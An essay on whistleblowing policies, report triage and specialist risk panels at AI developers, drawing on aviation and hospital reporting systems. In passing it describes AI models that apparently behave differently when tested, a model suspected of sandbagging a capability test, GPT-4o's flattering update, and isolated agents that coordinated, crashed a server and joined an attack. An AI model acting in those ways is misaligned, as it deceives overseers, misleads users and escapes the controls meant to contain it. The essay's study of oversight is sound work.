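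OpenAI has a written rule that comes close to addressing this problem, but it applies only in the European Union. There, OpenAI promises that only authorized staff will learn who made a report, or see details that could give the reporter away, unless the reporter agrees or the law demands it. AIWI's *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) criticizes the company for putting the consent requirement in the EU appendix alone. Elsewhere, OpenAI makes a general promise to share what staff report only with a limited number of people who need to know. Those people could include the launch lead, who arguably needs to know which test the investigators are asking about.

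If a reporter can't stay anonymous, how she is treated afterwards matters more. For some kinds of case, including retaliation and harassment, OpenAI may contact her 30 to 45 days after the investigation closes to ask whether she has suffered for speaking up. That check could miss a resentful manager who waits for the next annual performance review to retaliate. The Future of Life Institute looks for at least 12 months of monitoring, and gave each of the nine companies it assessed a 0 on this measure.

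### Dangers that no rule covers

In another version of the case, the company runs the virus test and the model passes. Reading the transcripts, the engineer notices that the model seems to recognize when it is being tested, and she suspects it would be more helpful to a real attacker. Nobody has skipped a step, and the company's safety framework has no rule about what to do when a model can tell it is being tested.

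At OpenAI, her report would count as a safety concern, because the company's examples include emerging risks from new model capabilities. She would get the review without a deadline. At Anthropic, her concern falls outside the published policy. The company told the Future of Life Institute that its whistleblowing rules also cover credible safety concerns that may break no specific policy, including scenarios in which people lose control of an AI system. It also has a broader internal whistleblowing policy but hasn't published it, so outsiders can't tell who would read her report or how soon. At xAI, she might have no channel at all. In the answers collected in the Future of Life Institute's *Whistleblowing policies* (2025), xAI listed only violations of laws and regulations as covered.

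The firmest procedures therefore apply to broken rules, for good reasons. Investigators can compare what someone did with what a rule required, and a person who may lose his job is owed a careful process. But many of the dangers that make insiders' knowledge valuable are new ones that the people who write safety frameworks haven't thought of yet. An employee who reports one of these gets the slower or less visible procedure.

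Some laws outside AI protect people who report a danger even if no rule has been broken. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections Comments* (2025), a submission on California's AI policy, lists several American examples. One federal statute protects railway workers who report a hazardous safety or security condition in good faith, and another protects disclosures of a "substantial and specific danger to public health or safety". An AI developer could use similar wording for its own channel and promise an answer, with reasons, by a fixed date. Management might still answer that it has considered the danger and accepts it, but the person who reported it would know that someone had understood the point and could decide whether to take it further.

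### What the other developers disclose

By June 2026, only two of the nine companies rated by the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic and OpenAI, had published a whistleblowing policy. Google DeepMind relies on unpublished internal policies and on Google's public code of conduct, which lists ways to raise a concern and forbids retaliation. In the Future of Life Institute's 2025 survey, Google DeepMind described better terms than any other company that answered. It said it acknowledges a report within seven days, gives updates within 30 and reaches a final outcome within 90, and that reporters may go to regulators if it misses those deadlines. Employees with access to the internal policies can check these terms, but prospective employees and legislators have to rely on the company's description.

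Only Meta's personnel can read its whistleblower policy, though its code of conduct includes a public summary. Meta told the institute that it was developing separate procedures for reporting catastrophic risks and breaches of its safety framework, the Advanced AI Scaling Framework. All these reports would end up with an internal governance body, the Chief AI Officer and the Director of Alignment and Risk. Since a Chief AI Officer is presumably responsible for the models staff would be complaining about, Meta may be creating the same conflict that Anthropic has with its RSO.

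xAI told the institute in 2025 that staff could report to a manager, the legal department, human resources or a public authority. It accepted anonymous reports but specified no technical means of protecting the reporter's identity, and it set no deadlines. It didn't answer the 2026 survey. The Future of Life Institute doesn't rate Microsoft, but names it, along with Volkswagen and Siemens, as a large company that publishes yearly whistleblowing statistics. Unless Microsoft separates out the reports about AI, its totals can't show how it handles them.

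The table gives average scores from the Future of Life Institute's *Whistleblowing Policy Quality Analysis* (2025), which covered eight developers, and from the 2026 edition, which added Mistral. The institute scores each company's policy from 0 to 10 on 29 items, such as anonymous reporting, protection for investigators and a right of appeal. The November 2025 scores predate Anthropic's first published policy and OpenAI's revised one, so they describe arrangements that no longer apply. The newer scores use evidence up to 3 June 2026 and include both changes.

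| Developer | November 2025 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 4.7 | 5.7 |
| Google DeepMind | 4.9 | 5.6 |
| OpenAI | 4.8 | 5.4 |
| Meta | 2.2 | 4.7 |
| xAI | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Alibaba | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Mistral | Not rated | 0.5 |
| DeepSeek | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Z.ai | 0.0 | 0.0 |

The order of the top three means very little. The institute combines published documents with what companies tell it, and it admits it can't verify their claims. This is how Google DeepMind came first in 2025 without publishing its internal whistleblowing policies. Meta's rise is also partly due to its survey answers, because its score for AI-specific provisions went from 0 to 8 while it was still developing some of the procedures.

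Several scores are hard to reconcile with the evidence. OpenAI's score for anonymous two-way reporting fell from 10 in 2025 to 0 in 2026, although the Integrity Line offers it. OpenAI also received full marks for prompt acknowledgement and feedback, although its deadlines for these don't apply to safety concerns. Google DeepMind received 0 for acknowledging reports within seven days, although it told the institute that it does so.

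The gap between the top four and the rest is too large for such anomalies to explain. But the institute gives a 0 wherever it finds no information, so a low score can mean that a company has a poor system or that it discloses little. DeepSeek, for example, may have an internal channel that it hasn't made public.

### AIWI's campaign

Pressure to publish these policies has come partly from AIWI, which began its Publish Your Policies campaign in July 2025 with more than 35 signatories, including former employees of AI companies, lawyers and academics. Whistleblower-Netzwerk (2025), the German nonprofit that hosts AIWI, asked companies to first publish their whistleblowing policies and then provide evidence of how well they work. Only OpenAI had published its policies, after the scandal over its exit agreements. The Information reported that one unnamed company answered the campaign with a cease-and-desist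 letter.

Anthropic published its RSP policy that December. AIWI praised it as the first AI company to do so without pressure from a scandal or a regulator. That praise is slightly overstated, because California's SB 53 was about to require an anonymous internal channel. AIWI also asked how the published policy fits with the company's other rules. Anthropic partly answered this in its survey response, confirming that a separate internal policy covers breaches of law and of other company rules.

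AIWI found more to criticize at OpenAI. Working with outside specialists, it reviewed the company's three-page 2024 policy and made 13 recommendations. One major objection was that the legal team, whose job is to protect the company, had too much control over reports. Transformer made the same criticism in December 2025. In January 2026, OpenAI replaced the policy with a 13-page version that gives Compliance the central role. AIWI judged that the new version at least partly met eight of the 13 recommendations, including three of the five it considered critical. OpenAI said it had begun the revision before AIWI's findings arrived, so it isn't clear how much of the change the campaign caused.

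AIWI could not tell how independent the Compliance team is from the legal department and from executives. It found no way for a reporter to appeal the outcome or go directly to the board's Safety and Security Committee. If Compliance decides that skipping the virus test was a properly made business decision, the engineer's remaining option under the policy is an outside authority. The policy also doesn't promise the monthly updates that California law requires for some reports, or a separate process for complaints about senior leaders. The Future of Life Institute nonetheless gave OpenAI 10 out of 10 for having a separate channel for reports about executives. The two disagree even though AIWI supported the institute's research on these policies.

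AIWI advises insiders to consult an independent lawyer before they report anything serious internally. It points out that people who reported internally first account for 95 percent of the retaliation cases documented by the US Securities and Exchange Commission. But most people report internally first, including, by AIWI's account, 75 percent of those whose cases at the commission succeeded in 2021. A company also can't easily retaliate against someone whose report it never learns about. The engineer would want to know what share of internal reporters suffer retaliation, and these figures don't show that.

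### Numbers of reports and outcomes

None of the nine rated developers regularly publishes how many reports it receives or what it does about them. The Future of Life Institute gave all of them 0 for measuring and tracking the results of their reporting systems. AIWI credits Anthropic with informally sharing some information about use of its channel in a review with METR, and with committing to monitor compliance with its reporting policy through internal and external reviews. Anthropic also plans to commission an outside review, roughly once a year, of whether it has kept the RSP's main procedural commitments. The reviewer could check that the board received its quarterly updates, but the review covers only procedure, so it wouldn't establish whether the company was right to dismiss a particular report.

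AIWI wants companies to track the number of reports, the share that are anonymous, the rate of retaliation and reporters' satisfaction with the process. The number of reports alone would mislead, as error counts did in the hospitals Edmondson studied. For safety concerns, the most useful figure would be how many reports led the company to run a test, delay a launch or change a safeguard. Developers could also publish short accounts of individual cases, such as "an employee reported that we had skipped a test, and we ran it two weeks after the launch". If the engineer who reported a problem was one of only three people who knew about it, the company would have to wait a year or so before publishing her case, or leave out enough detail that her colleagues couldn't recognize it.

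## Do real warnings get lost when everyone can report?

An engineer who reports a skipped virus test competes for a reviewer's attention with everyone else who filed a report that week, some of whom will have misread a log or repeated a rumour. People who would limit reporting to specialists argue that most employees know too little about testing to tell a dangerous result from an odd one. A salesperson who finds a transcript of a model explaining how to break into a bank's network may not know that a colleague in security requested it for a test. If reports like this pile up, reviewers begin to skim, and they give the engineer's report as little time as the salesperson's.

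Some reports may also be self-serving. In *Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems*, Stubben and Welch (2020) raise the possibility that underperforming employees who expect to be fired will file frivolous complaints to gain legal protection.

Evidence from air traffic control partly supports the worry about attention. Controllers' software sounds an alert when two aircraft seem to be getting too close. Homendy (2026), in *On The NTSB Final Report on the DCA Midair Collision*, cites an estimate that 81 to 87 percent of these alerts are a nuisance, and warns that so many may dull controllers' reactions to the critical ones. In a sample of 607 alerts, controllers did not respond to 44 percent of those around airports. No errors followed in those cases, and people learn to ignore alarms through such experiences. But in the collision that Homendy analyses, the controller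 responded to the last alert within about six seconds, even though alerts had been sounding throughout the previous half hour.

### How many false alarms are too many?

Suppose an AI developer has 2,000 staff and faces four serious hazards a year. Five people can see each hazard, and each has a 30 percent chance of reporting it. If they decide independently, the chance that all five stay silent is 0.7 to the fifth power, or about 17 percent. At least one person therefore reports a given hazard about 83 percent of the time, so the company learns of an average of 3.3 of the four hazards each year.

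Suppose that all five take their cue from one manager, who stays silent 70 percent of the time. The company then hears about only 30 percent of the hazards, or 1.2 a year. It still receives an average of six genuine reports a year, because the reports now arrive five at a time. Anyone who looked only at the total would not notice that the company was missing more than twice as many hazards as before.

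Staff also raise 200 false alarms a year, and each takes five hours to check. With independent reporters, there are about 60 false alarms for every hazard caught, but checking all 200 takes only 1,000 hours a year, a little over half of one full-time job. That is about 300 hours for each hazard caught.

The objection is stronger if serious hazards are rarer. If one occurs every four years, the company checks about 960 false alarms for each hazard it catches, which takes 4,800 hours. That is still less than three years of one person's work, and worth spending to catch a hazard that could kill people. If every employee raises two false alarms a year, checking them takes 20,000 hours a year, or about 11 full-time jobs. A rich company could pay for that too. If it hires no extra reviewers, each report gets 15 minutes instead of five hours. The last row of the table is based on the assumption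 that reviewers with so little time recognize only one genuine report in five.

| Invented scenario | Hazards caught, out of four | False alarms per hazard caught | Hours spent on false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 false alarms, independent reporters | 3.3 | 60 | 1,000 |
| 200 false alarms, everyone follows one manager | 1.2 | 167 | 1,000 |
| 4,000 false alarms, enough reviewers | 3.3 | 1,200 | 20,000 |
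| 4,000 false alarms, no extra reviewers | 1.1 | 3,800 | 1,000 |

Letting only safety specialists report would reduce false alarms, but the company could miss more real hazards. Suppose one of the five people who can see each hazard is a specialist, who reports it with probability 0.6 because reporting is part of her job. If only specialists may report, the company learns of 60 percent of hazards. If everyone may report, the chance that at least one of the five speaks up rises to 90 percent. Even if reviewers would read the specialists' reports perfectly when only they may report, they would have to overlook more than about 54 percent of the genuine reports in the open channel before it caught fewer hazards. The open channel could also catch fewer if people left reporting to one another, but each of the five, including the specialist, would have to speak up less than about 17 percent of the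 time.

The objection is most convincing when few people have the expertise to check reports. Suppose six people at the company understand virus tests, and the company can't quickly hire another. If staff raise 400 false alarms about biology, checking them takes 2,000 hours that those six would otherwise spend on the tests. False alarms would also do far more harm if each one held up a launch. If each caused a one-day delay, 200 would add up to more than six months, which is a good reason to let everyone raise a flag without letting a flag stop a launch by itself.

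### What company hotlines show

Stubben and Welch tested whether firms that receive more reports through their reporting systems later face more government fines and lawsuits. NAVEX Global, which makes the reporting tool that Anthropic uses, gave them data on nearly two million reports to more than 1,000 publicly traded US firms. They couldn't read the reports, but they could see what kind of issue each concerned, how much information it contained, how often managers looked at it and how the review ended. They used regression, a statistical method that accounts for other measured differences between firms.

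The firms with the most reports had fewer material lawsuits and fines, and smaller ones, which suggests that more reports don't simply mean more problems. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Internal Whistleblowing’s Counterintuitive Impact on Lawsuits and Settlements* (2018), the researchers' summary of an earlier version of the study, gives the size of the differences. Firms that used their internal reporting systems one standard deviation more (a common measure of how much firms differ) had 3.9 percent fewer pending lawsuits the next year and paid 8.9 percent less in settlements. Over three years, the differences were 6.9 percent and 20.4 percent. Heavier use also wasn't associated with more reports to regulators.

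None of this proves that the reports prevented lawsuits. The heavy users were also older and more profitable, and firms with weak governance used their systems less. A well-run firm may both encourage reports and give people fewer reasons to sue, and a regression can't fully control for good management. The researchers' partial answer is that a firm with serious problems should have both more reports and more lawsuits, so differences in how many problems firms have would tend to hide the link between more reports and fewer lawsuits.

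The study is reasonable evidence that a high volume of reports doesn't usually overwhelm management. It is weaker evidence about technical warnings, because 54.9 percent of the reports concerned personnel matters such as harassment and discrimination, which a manager can understand without expertise in machine learning. Only 8.1 percent concerned workplace safety.

*The Value of Whistleblowing and Hotline Reporting*, an article by Welch for NAVEX, says that second-hand reports are more credible than people used to think. NAVEX sells reporting systems, so it has an interest in that conclusion, but if the claim is right, a company shouldn't turn people away because they only heard about a problem. *Whistleblowers Are a Sign of Healthy Companies*, also from NAVEX, reports that compliance officers told the researchers many leadership teams had a goal of zero reports, which a company can achieve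 by never telling employees that the reporting system exists.

### How NASA sorts 12,000 reports a month

The Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS), which NASA runs, has taken reports from across American aviation for 50 years. NASA (2026) traces the system to December 1974, when a TWA airliner hit a mountain in Virginia after its crew misunderstood a clearance from air traffic control. Six weeks earlier, another airline's crew had made the same mistake there and narrowly missed the mountain, but that airline had warned only its own pilots. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates flying, asked NASA to run a shared system because NASA has no role in enforcement. Pilots, controllers, mechanics and cabin crew can use it. To encourage reporting, the FAA waives penalties for many accidental violations if the person reports to NASA within ten days.

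ASRS received about 400 reports a month in its early days. In June 2026 it received 11,992, according to NASA's *General Aviation in Complex Airspace* (2026), and issued 35 safety alerts, or roughly one for every 340 reports. Many of the other reports still describe real mistakes that researchers can study later.

According to NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing*, two analysts screen each report within five working days and decide how much more attention it needs. Every expert analyst has at least ten years' experience in a job such as flying, air traffic control or maintenance (NASA, 2021). The analysts combine reports of the same event into one record and may telephone a reporter to clarify a detail. They select some reports for full analysis, remove the names and add these reports to a public database. If a report describes a hazard, NASA sends an alert to whoever can fix it, and time-critical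 problems have their own category. In 2023, for example, an alert led Los Angeles airport to promise to enlarge a painted warning that pilots might not see in bad weather.

NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) shows that experts can read 12,000 reports a month without closing the channel to anyone. But NASA can't order anyone to fix the problems reported. Its August 2026 newsletter printed a report from a controller who had watched a small plane cross the path of a jet landing at Teterboro, near New York. The controller was "absolutely begging" someone to review the approach and wrote that colleagues had been complaining about it for years. ASRS also can't show how many serious warnings its experts overlook, and NASA concedes that the number of accidents the system has prevented is unknowable.

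### Warnings that people received

On 29 January 2025, an Army helicopter and an airliner collided near Washington's Reagan airport, killing all 67 people on board both aircraft. Between February 2020 and October 2024, one reporting programme for airline pilots had collected 85 reports of close calls between helicopters and airplanes near the airport. The Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) and several other systems held more. After a near miss in 2013, a working group formed by the tower's controllers proposed moving or closing the stretch of helicopter route beside the airport. It later asked the FAA to mark collision hotspots on the pilots' chart. The FAA refused because it used the term "hotspot" for traffic on the ground. Members of the group recalled senior management giving little explanation of why the route hadn't been moved.

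Overload doesn't explain this well, because the controllers had already identified the danger and told the people in charge. But the FAA's reviewers also sorted events badly. An automated system flagged 874 events around the airport between June 2022 and May 2025, and the reviewers classified none of them as a near midair collision. According to Homendy, the reviewers focused largely on whether anyone had broken a rule, and they didn't normally search the voluntary reports. An AI developer whose reviewers ask only whether an event breached the safety framework could make the same mistake.

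The Army had the opposite problem of too few reports. Its helicopter pilots said they felt comfortable raising concerns, but the brigade's pilots had filed no hazard reports in the year before the crash.

Hospital staff complain about the lack of response too. *Handling Features of Patient Safety Incident Reporting Software* collected comments from 52 people who had seen shortcomings in how hospitals process incident reports. Nineteen comments were about reports rarely leading to change, 14 about failures to share lessons, 12 about a lack of feedback and six about long delays. No category was about the number of reports. But people who file reports can't see how many the reviewer has to read. If there were too many, they would notice slow or missing replies, so the comments don't show whether overload caused the weak follow-up.

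Weak follow-up may discourage future reports. In *Policy implementers’ perspectives of the implementation of the national guidelines*, a study of South African public hospitals, a junior doctor said there was little motivation to fill in forms when nobody knew what happened to them. *Medication Errors in Secondary Care Hospitals in Kuwait* found that 77.4 percent of health workers had filed no incident reports in the past year. Asked what discouraged them, 31.3 percent cited the lack of feedback and 30.3 percent cited the length and complexity of the forms.

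Some companies may not intend to follow up on reports. In *The Difficulty of Being Good*, Soltes quotes a lawyer who thinks that many employers create hotlines mainly to protect themselves from liability. Even a hotline that a company intends to act on can do harm if offenders face little punishment. *Internal whistleblowing systems without proper sanctions may backfire* (2023) bases this warning on a laboratory experiment in which punishment for misconduct was mild and hesitant.

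### Sorting without shutting people out

A company can get better reports without making them longer. A short form could ask what the person saw, where the evidence is, how sure she is, how bad the harm could be and when it will be too late to act. *Analysis of health care professionals' incident reports on medical devices in Croatia* sensibly notes that a report needs only enough detail to trigger an investigation. The salesperson could complete such a form in five minutes by attaching the transcript and saying he doesn't know where it came from. The questions about harm and timing would help reviewers decide what to read first. Air traffic controllers face a similar problem, because their conflict alerts look and sound the same however serious the danger. The National Transportation Safety Board, which Homendy chairs, wants the FAA to change that.

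Two-stage triage saves the most time. In the worst case in the table, with 4,000 false alarms a year, two people each spend 15 minutes on every report, and either can send it on for a full five-hour check. If they send on a tenth of the false alarms, the whole process takes about 4,000 hours instead of 20,000, or a little over two full-time jobs. Each reader might miss 30 percent of the genuine reports, but if their mistakes are independent, both will miss only 9 percent. They should therefore read separately and come from different teams, because two people with the same training may well overlook the same thing.

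*Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) describes a similar first step at an AI lab, where employees report worrying model behaviour in an internal chat channel and staff then judge how intensively to investigate each incident. Developers will be tempted to have a model do this first reading. The FAA already uses AI to sort pilots' reports, and in Gizmodo's *FAA Could Have Prevented Fatal D.C. Plane Collision, Investigation Finds*, Homendy warns that this must not lead to some being discounted. An AI developer has another reason for caution, because the model sorting the reports may be the one that staff are reporting. A model could safely help to find similar reports or put them in order, as long as a person still reads each one.

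Grouping duplicates cuts the work further. The Air Charter Safety Foundation's *2025 ASAP Annual Safety Overview* counted 2,079 reports about 1,458 events, so grouping them by event would have left reviewers with 30 percent fewer cases. Reviewers should still keep every account, because one person may have noticed what the others missed. They should also record whether people saw the problem themselves or all heard about it from the same colleague. Reviewers also need to compare events with each other. Each close call near Reagan airport was a separate event, and the danger became obvious only to people who looked at where they all happened.

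Companies need to budget for feedback. *Incident reporting systems*, a comparison of two hospital divisions, cites World Health Organization guidance that even simple systems need resources for follow-up and replies. Feedback also helps answer the objection that staff lack context. If a reviewer tells the salesperson that the transcript came from a security test, and shows him how to recognize one, he probably won't report the next one. The company could also publish anonymized examples, as NASA does in its monthly newsletter, so that all 2,000 staff can learn from a false alarm.

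### Alarms that nobody can prove false

Aviation investigators can often check a report because radar records how close two aircraft came. Investigators at an AI developer may have no comparable record. Suppose an engineer reports that a model seems to have deliberately done badly on a test for dangerous abilities. Investigators rerun the test and get a normal score. She may have been wrong, or the behaviour may appear only under conditions they failed to reproduce. If the company replaces the model six months later, it may never learn which explanation was right.

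The calculation above assumed that the company could tell which 200 reports were false. If ten of them concerned real hazards that nobody could confirm, the company would be missing far more than it thought, and reviewers who studied its records would learn to distrust that kind of report. A reporting system can still be useful without settling every case, as NASA's is, even though NASA doesn't verify the reports it publishes. But a pilot who reads about a confusing runway sign can go and check it, while nobody could confirm the ten hazards in this example.

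Aviation also produces more near misses. *The Safety Action Feedback and Engagement (SAFE) Loop*, a study of hospital reporting, explains that such systems are based on the premise that many near misses come before a serious accident and share its causes. Thousands of flights use the same runway, so reports of a fault there can form a pattern before a serious accident. A developer trains only a few frontier models a year, each different from the last. Its only warning may be a single strange transcript, and grouping and counting reports won't help much with that.

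Developers could mark such cases as unresolved instead of closing them as false alarms. The reviewer would write down what evidence would settle the question and reopen the case when a similar report arrived or someone built a better test. The people deciding whether to launch a model could then see how many unresolved reports concerned it.

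## What do panels of specialists catch, and what do they miss?

When an engineer finds a strange transcript, somebody has to decide what it means and whether it should delay a launch. Developers usually give that job to a small group of experts or a senior officer. They make formal risk calls, which are recorded judgements about whether a model has reached a dangerous capability or whether its safeguards are good enough. A company can have good reasons to let only specialists make these calls, even if it lets everyone raise concerns.

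### The case for specialists

Anthropic's RSP sets two narrow thresholds for models that could help make biological or chemical weapons. The first covers models that could significantly help someone with an undergraduate science degree make a known weapon. The second covers models that could give a well-funded team the skills to develop a new one, so that it wouldn't have to recruit one of perhaps a few hundred leading experts. An employee who sees a model answer a hard question about viruses can't tell which threshold it meets, if either. A biologist who knows the threat model (the particular way a model might lead to harm) knows which steps people usually fail at and can test the model on them.

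Some of the evidence is also too dangerous to share widely. A list of the questions that got past a safety filter would help an attacker get past it too. Until July 2026, Anthropic promised to share its unredacted risk reports with all staff who had regular clearance. It then set the present minimum of 200 readers, explaining that some information could be both important to the assessment and too sensitive to share across a growing company.

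A company can also hold specialists to a standard. Under its Frontier Governance Framework, OpenAI records why it considers a model's risks acceptable and what foreseeable conditions might invalidate that reasoning. This record draws on recommendations from its Safety Advisory Group. OpenAI has treated some models as having crossed a threshold because it couldn't rule out that they had. A year later, an auditor could check whether the group was as cautious about the next model, but could hardly check 200 employees' hunches for the same consistency.

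A biologist tests for the dangers she already has in mind, and a panel that meets to discuss weapons and hacking may never ask about any other danger. This greatly weakens the case for letting only specialists raise the alarm. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the frameworks of 12 developers on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Most scored near zero on commitments to look for previously unknown risks.

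### Who sits on the panels, and who can overrule them

OpenAI fills its Safety Advisory Group with company leaders from different functions. Top leadership appoints them and decides whether to follow their advice.

The Safety and Security Committee, which oversees those decisions, is made up of part-time directors of the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation. When OpenAI released its o1 model in 2024, it said that company leadership would brief the committee on safety evaluations for major releases, and that the committee and the full board could delay a launch. Not For Private Gain (2026), a coalition critical of OpenAI's conversion into a public benefit corporation, reports that the committee can now also require safeguards or halt a release.

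The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, testified in the trial between Elon Musk and Sam Altman that it had formally requested a delay twice, and that its requests for more data had delayed a model many other times. He said nobody had pushed back. His testimony is unusually good evidence that a panel changes decisions, although the public doesn't know what worried the committee or whether the delays led to better safeguards.

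The panel's weak point is that its part-time directors may not know to ask about something executives leave out of a briefing. Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the foundation had any staff dedicated to overseeing the company. In September 2026, Kolter was the only foundation director who didn't sit on the company's board. OpenAI had agreed to appoint a second such director within a year of its October 2025 restructuring.

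Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer makes the final decision jointly with the chief executive, rather than only advising. They then send the decision and the report to the board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body Anthropic set up whose trustees have no financial stake in the company and can choose some of its directors. Anthropic doesn't state in its Responsible Scaling Policy who appoints the officer, or what happens if the officer and the chief executive disagree.

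The board and the Trust also receive staff criticisms of the draft, so an expert who was overruled can still reach them, though usually after the decision. Their approval is required only when the case for going ahead depends heavily on marginal risk, the argument that Anthropic's models add relatively little to the danger that other companies' models already pose. An executive could make that argument about almost any model, so requiring a second opinion is sensible.

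Since April 2026, Anthropic has let the Trust request an external review of a risk report and approve the reviewers. Without such a request, the company must get a full external review only if the report both covers a model that crosses the threshold for automating AI research and omits important information from its public version.

In the February 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework, Google DeepMind named three councils that might review and approve its response when a model reaches an alert threshold: its AGI Safety Council, its Responsibility and Safety Council, and Google's Trust and Safety Compliance Council. Shane Legg, a co-founder of the company, leads the AGI Safety Council. Lila Ibrahim, the chief operating officer, and Helen King, a vice president, have chaired the Responsibility and Safety Council. The framework contains no rule on who picks the other members or who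 can overrule a council.

| Body | Who appoints it | What it sees | What it does | Who can overrule it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group | OpenAI's leadership | Evidence on capabilities and safeguards | Advises | The chief executive or a designee |
| OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee | The foundation's board | Briefings from company leadership | Oversees, and can delay or halt a release | Full terms not public |
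| Anthropic's RSO | Not stated in the RSP | The draft risk report and feedback on it | Decides with the chief executive | The board and the Trust, if marginal risk is a major argument |
| Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust | Its own trustees | Approved risk reports, staff feedback and regular briefings | Approves outside reviewers and some risk reports | No one named in the RSP |
| Google DeepMind's councils | Not stated in the framework | Plans for responding to an alert threshold | Review and approve the plans | Not stated in the framework |

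Other developers have disclosed less. Stelling and colleagues gave Anthropic 75 percent for having a dedicated risk officer, but the median score was zero. Seven of the 12 developers scored zero for involving internal auditors, and it was often unclear who made the final decision or held a veto. These scores cover only written commitments from 2025.

### Two warnings that reached the company

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT, that made it flatter users and endorse their doubts, anger and impulsive plans. The company began to withdraw it three days later. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, published that May, OpenAI admitted that some expert testers had felt before the launch that the model's behaviour was slightly off. But the standard evaluations looked good, and users in a trial seemed to like the new version. OpenAI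 chose to launch on those results despite the testers' unease, a decision it later called wrong.

The testers hadn't given executives a clear warning. OpenAI had discussed the risk of flattery before, but the testers were more worried about changes in tone and style, and none of the launch evaluations measured flattery. The user trial was also a poor check for it, because people who enjoy flattery tend to rate a flattering model highly. The testers had noticed something that the trial and evaluations couldn't detect, but they had no measurements to support it. OpenAI has since promised to block launches over problems with a model's behaviour even when the only evidence is a qualitative judgement and the user trials look good.

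In the second case, staff had much more specific evidence. On 10 February 2026, a shooter killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. The Wall Street Journal reported later that month that OpenAI's automated systems had flagged the shooter's ChatGPT account in June 2025 over descriptions of gun violence. About a dozen employees debated what to do, and some wanted to alert the Canadian police, but the company's leaders decided against it. OpenAI banned the account and, after the shooting, gave the police information about it. It said the activity had not met its standard for a referral, which required a credible and imminent risk of serious physical harm to others.

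The decision looks worse now than it could have in June. Many people write violent fiction or describe violent fantasies without hurting anyone, and reporting all of them would expose innocent people to police visits and teach others not to confide in a chatbot. Nobody can know whether a referral would have prevented the attack. But the employees who had read the conversations were judging this particular user, and the rule required a sign that an attack was imminent, which someone planning months ahead may never give. OpenAI later told the Canadian government that it had loosened its criteria and would have referred the account under the new ones.

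In both cases the concern reached people who could act on it, so more reporting channels would have made little difference. The specialists had no way to make the company answer their objection with more than the observation that users liked the model or that the account fell short of the standard.

Both cases became public because they ended badly. Executives may have overruled specialists many other times without harm, and the public would rarely hear about it. We can therefore learn from these two cases how good advice gets overruled, but not how often specialists are right when executives disagree with them.

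### How a panel gets used to danger

Specialists can also persuade themselves to ignore a warning. The space shuttle Challenger broke apart in January 1986, killing its crew of seven. In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan concluded that NASA's engineers and managers had gradually come to accept a fault that should have alarmed them. She found that they had mostly followed the safety rules, and she rejected the popular explanation that managers had knowingly broken them to keep to a schedule.

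The fault was in the rubber O-rings that sealed the joints of the shuttle's booster rockets. The design assumed that hot gas would not damage the rings, but engineers found damage after a flight in 1981. They calculated that the ring could lose more material and still seal, and classed the risk as acceptable. The next damaged ring seemed like a problem they already understood. When the damage got worse, they did more analysis and widened the range they considered normal. Vaughan called this the normalization of deviance, in which people repeatedly reinterpret signs of danger as acceptable until the signs no longer seem unusual.

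The evening before the Challenger launch, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the shuttle's boosters, advised against flying in the forecast cold. NASA officials challenged their data. The engineers had seen serious damage after a cold launch, but also some after a warm one, and they couldn't prove that cold was the cause. Thiokol's managers asked for a private discussion, overruled the engineers and recommended the launch. In effect, the engineers had to prove that flying was dangerous, when normally the people who wanted to fly had to show that it was safe.

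OpenAI's break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 has some of the same features. Not For Private Gain compiled the timeline from disclosures by the company and its researchers. In May, an OpenAI team noticed that AI agents working on separate tasks were communicating on an improvised message board, though they should have been isolated from each other. On 27 June, responders linked suspicious activity to a cybersecurity evaluation but advised that stopping it "was not required". The agents crashed an internal server on 4 July. OpenAI patched it and resumed its cyber evaluations three days later. Around 700 agents later took part in the attack. One employee admitted that "related incidents have been happening for a while".

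That last remark sounds very much like normalization, but the evidence also fits a simpler explanation. The people who first saw the message board reportedly didn't understand its significance, and people can't get used to a danger they haven't recognized. OpenAI's staff also had about two months to revise their idea of normal, while NASA's engineers had years. The responders' decision in June is better evidence of normalization, because they had seen enough to connect the activity with the evaluation and still let it continue.

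Thresholds can shift in a similar way. In July 2026, Anthropic revised its threshold for automated AI research to clarify that a model wouldn't meet the test for dramatic acceleration if overall progress was steady or slowing, even if progress would have been dramatically slower without AI tools. Anthropic wants to detect the start of runaway self-improvement, and if progress is steady, other factors may be cancelling out the acceleration. That reason is plausible, but the people who revise a threshold also know roughly where their latest models stand. Anthropic publishes and explains its changes, so outsiders can at least argue about each one. For the hardest judgements, it has also consulted its wider staff, including through a survey.

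Panels whose members share a training and a workplace are especially prone to shared mistakes, because each member finds the same explanation convincing. The problem is worse when executives appoint the members. If the Safety Advisory Group recommends a month's delay three times and the chief executive refuses each time, the members may start to recommend a week. After a year, the record would show that leadership had accepted nearly all the group's recent advice, because the group had learned what leadership would accept. An outside reviewer would have to read the group's early drafts or interview former members to find this out.

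A panel can protect itself by writing down before a test which result would make it stop, and by asking someone outside the group to approve any later change to that limit. OpenAI's practice of recording when its reasoning would no longer hold is a good start, but it works only if somebody rereads the record after a strange result.

### A right to an answer

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses and inspects civilian reactors, has a formal procedure for specialists who disagree with the agency. An employee can submit a differing professional opinion, a written objection to an established agency position on a technical, legal or policy matter. A senior manager then appoints a panel of people who weren't involved in the original decision. The panel usually has three members, one of them chosen from names the objector proposes. It writes a report, the manager issues a decision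 with reasons, and the objector can appeal to a more senior official. Objectors can also ask the agency to publish the file.

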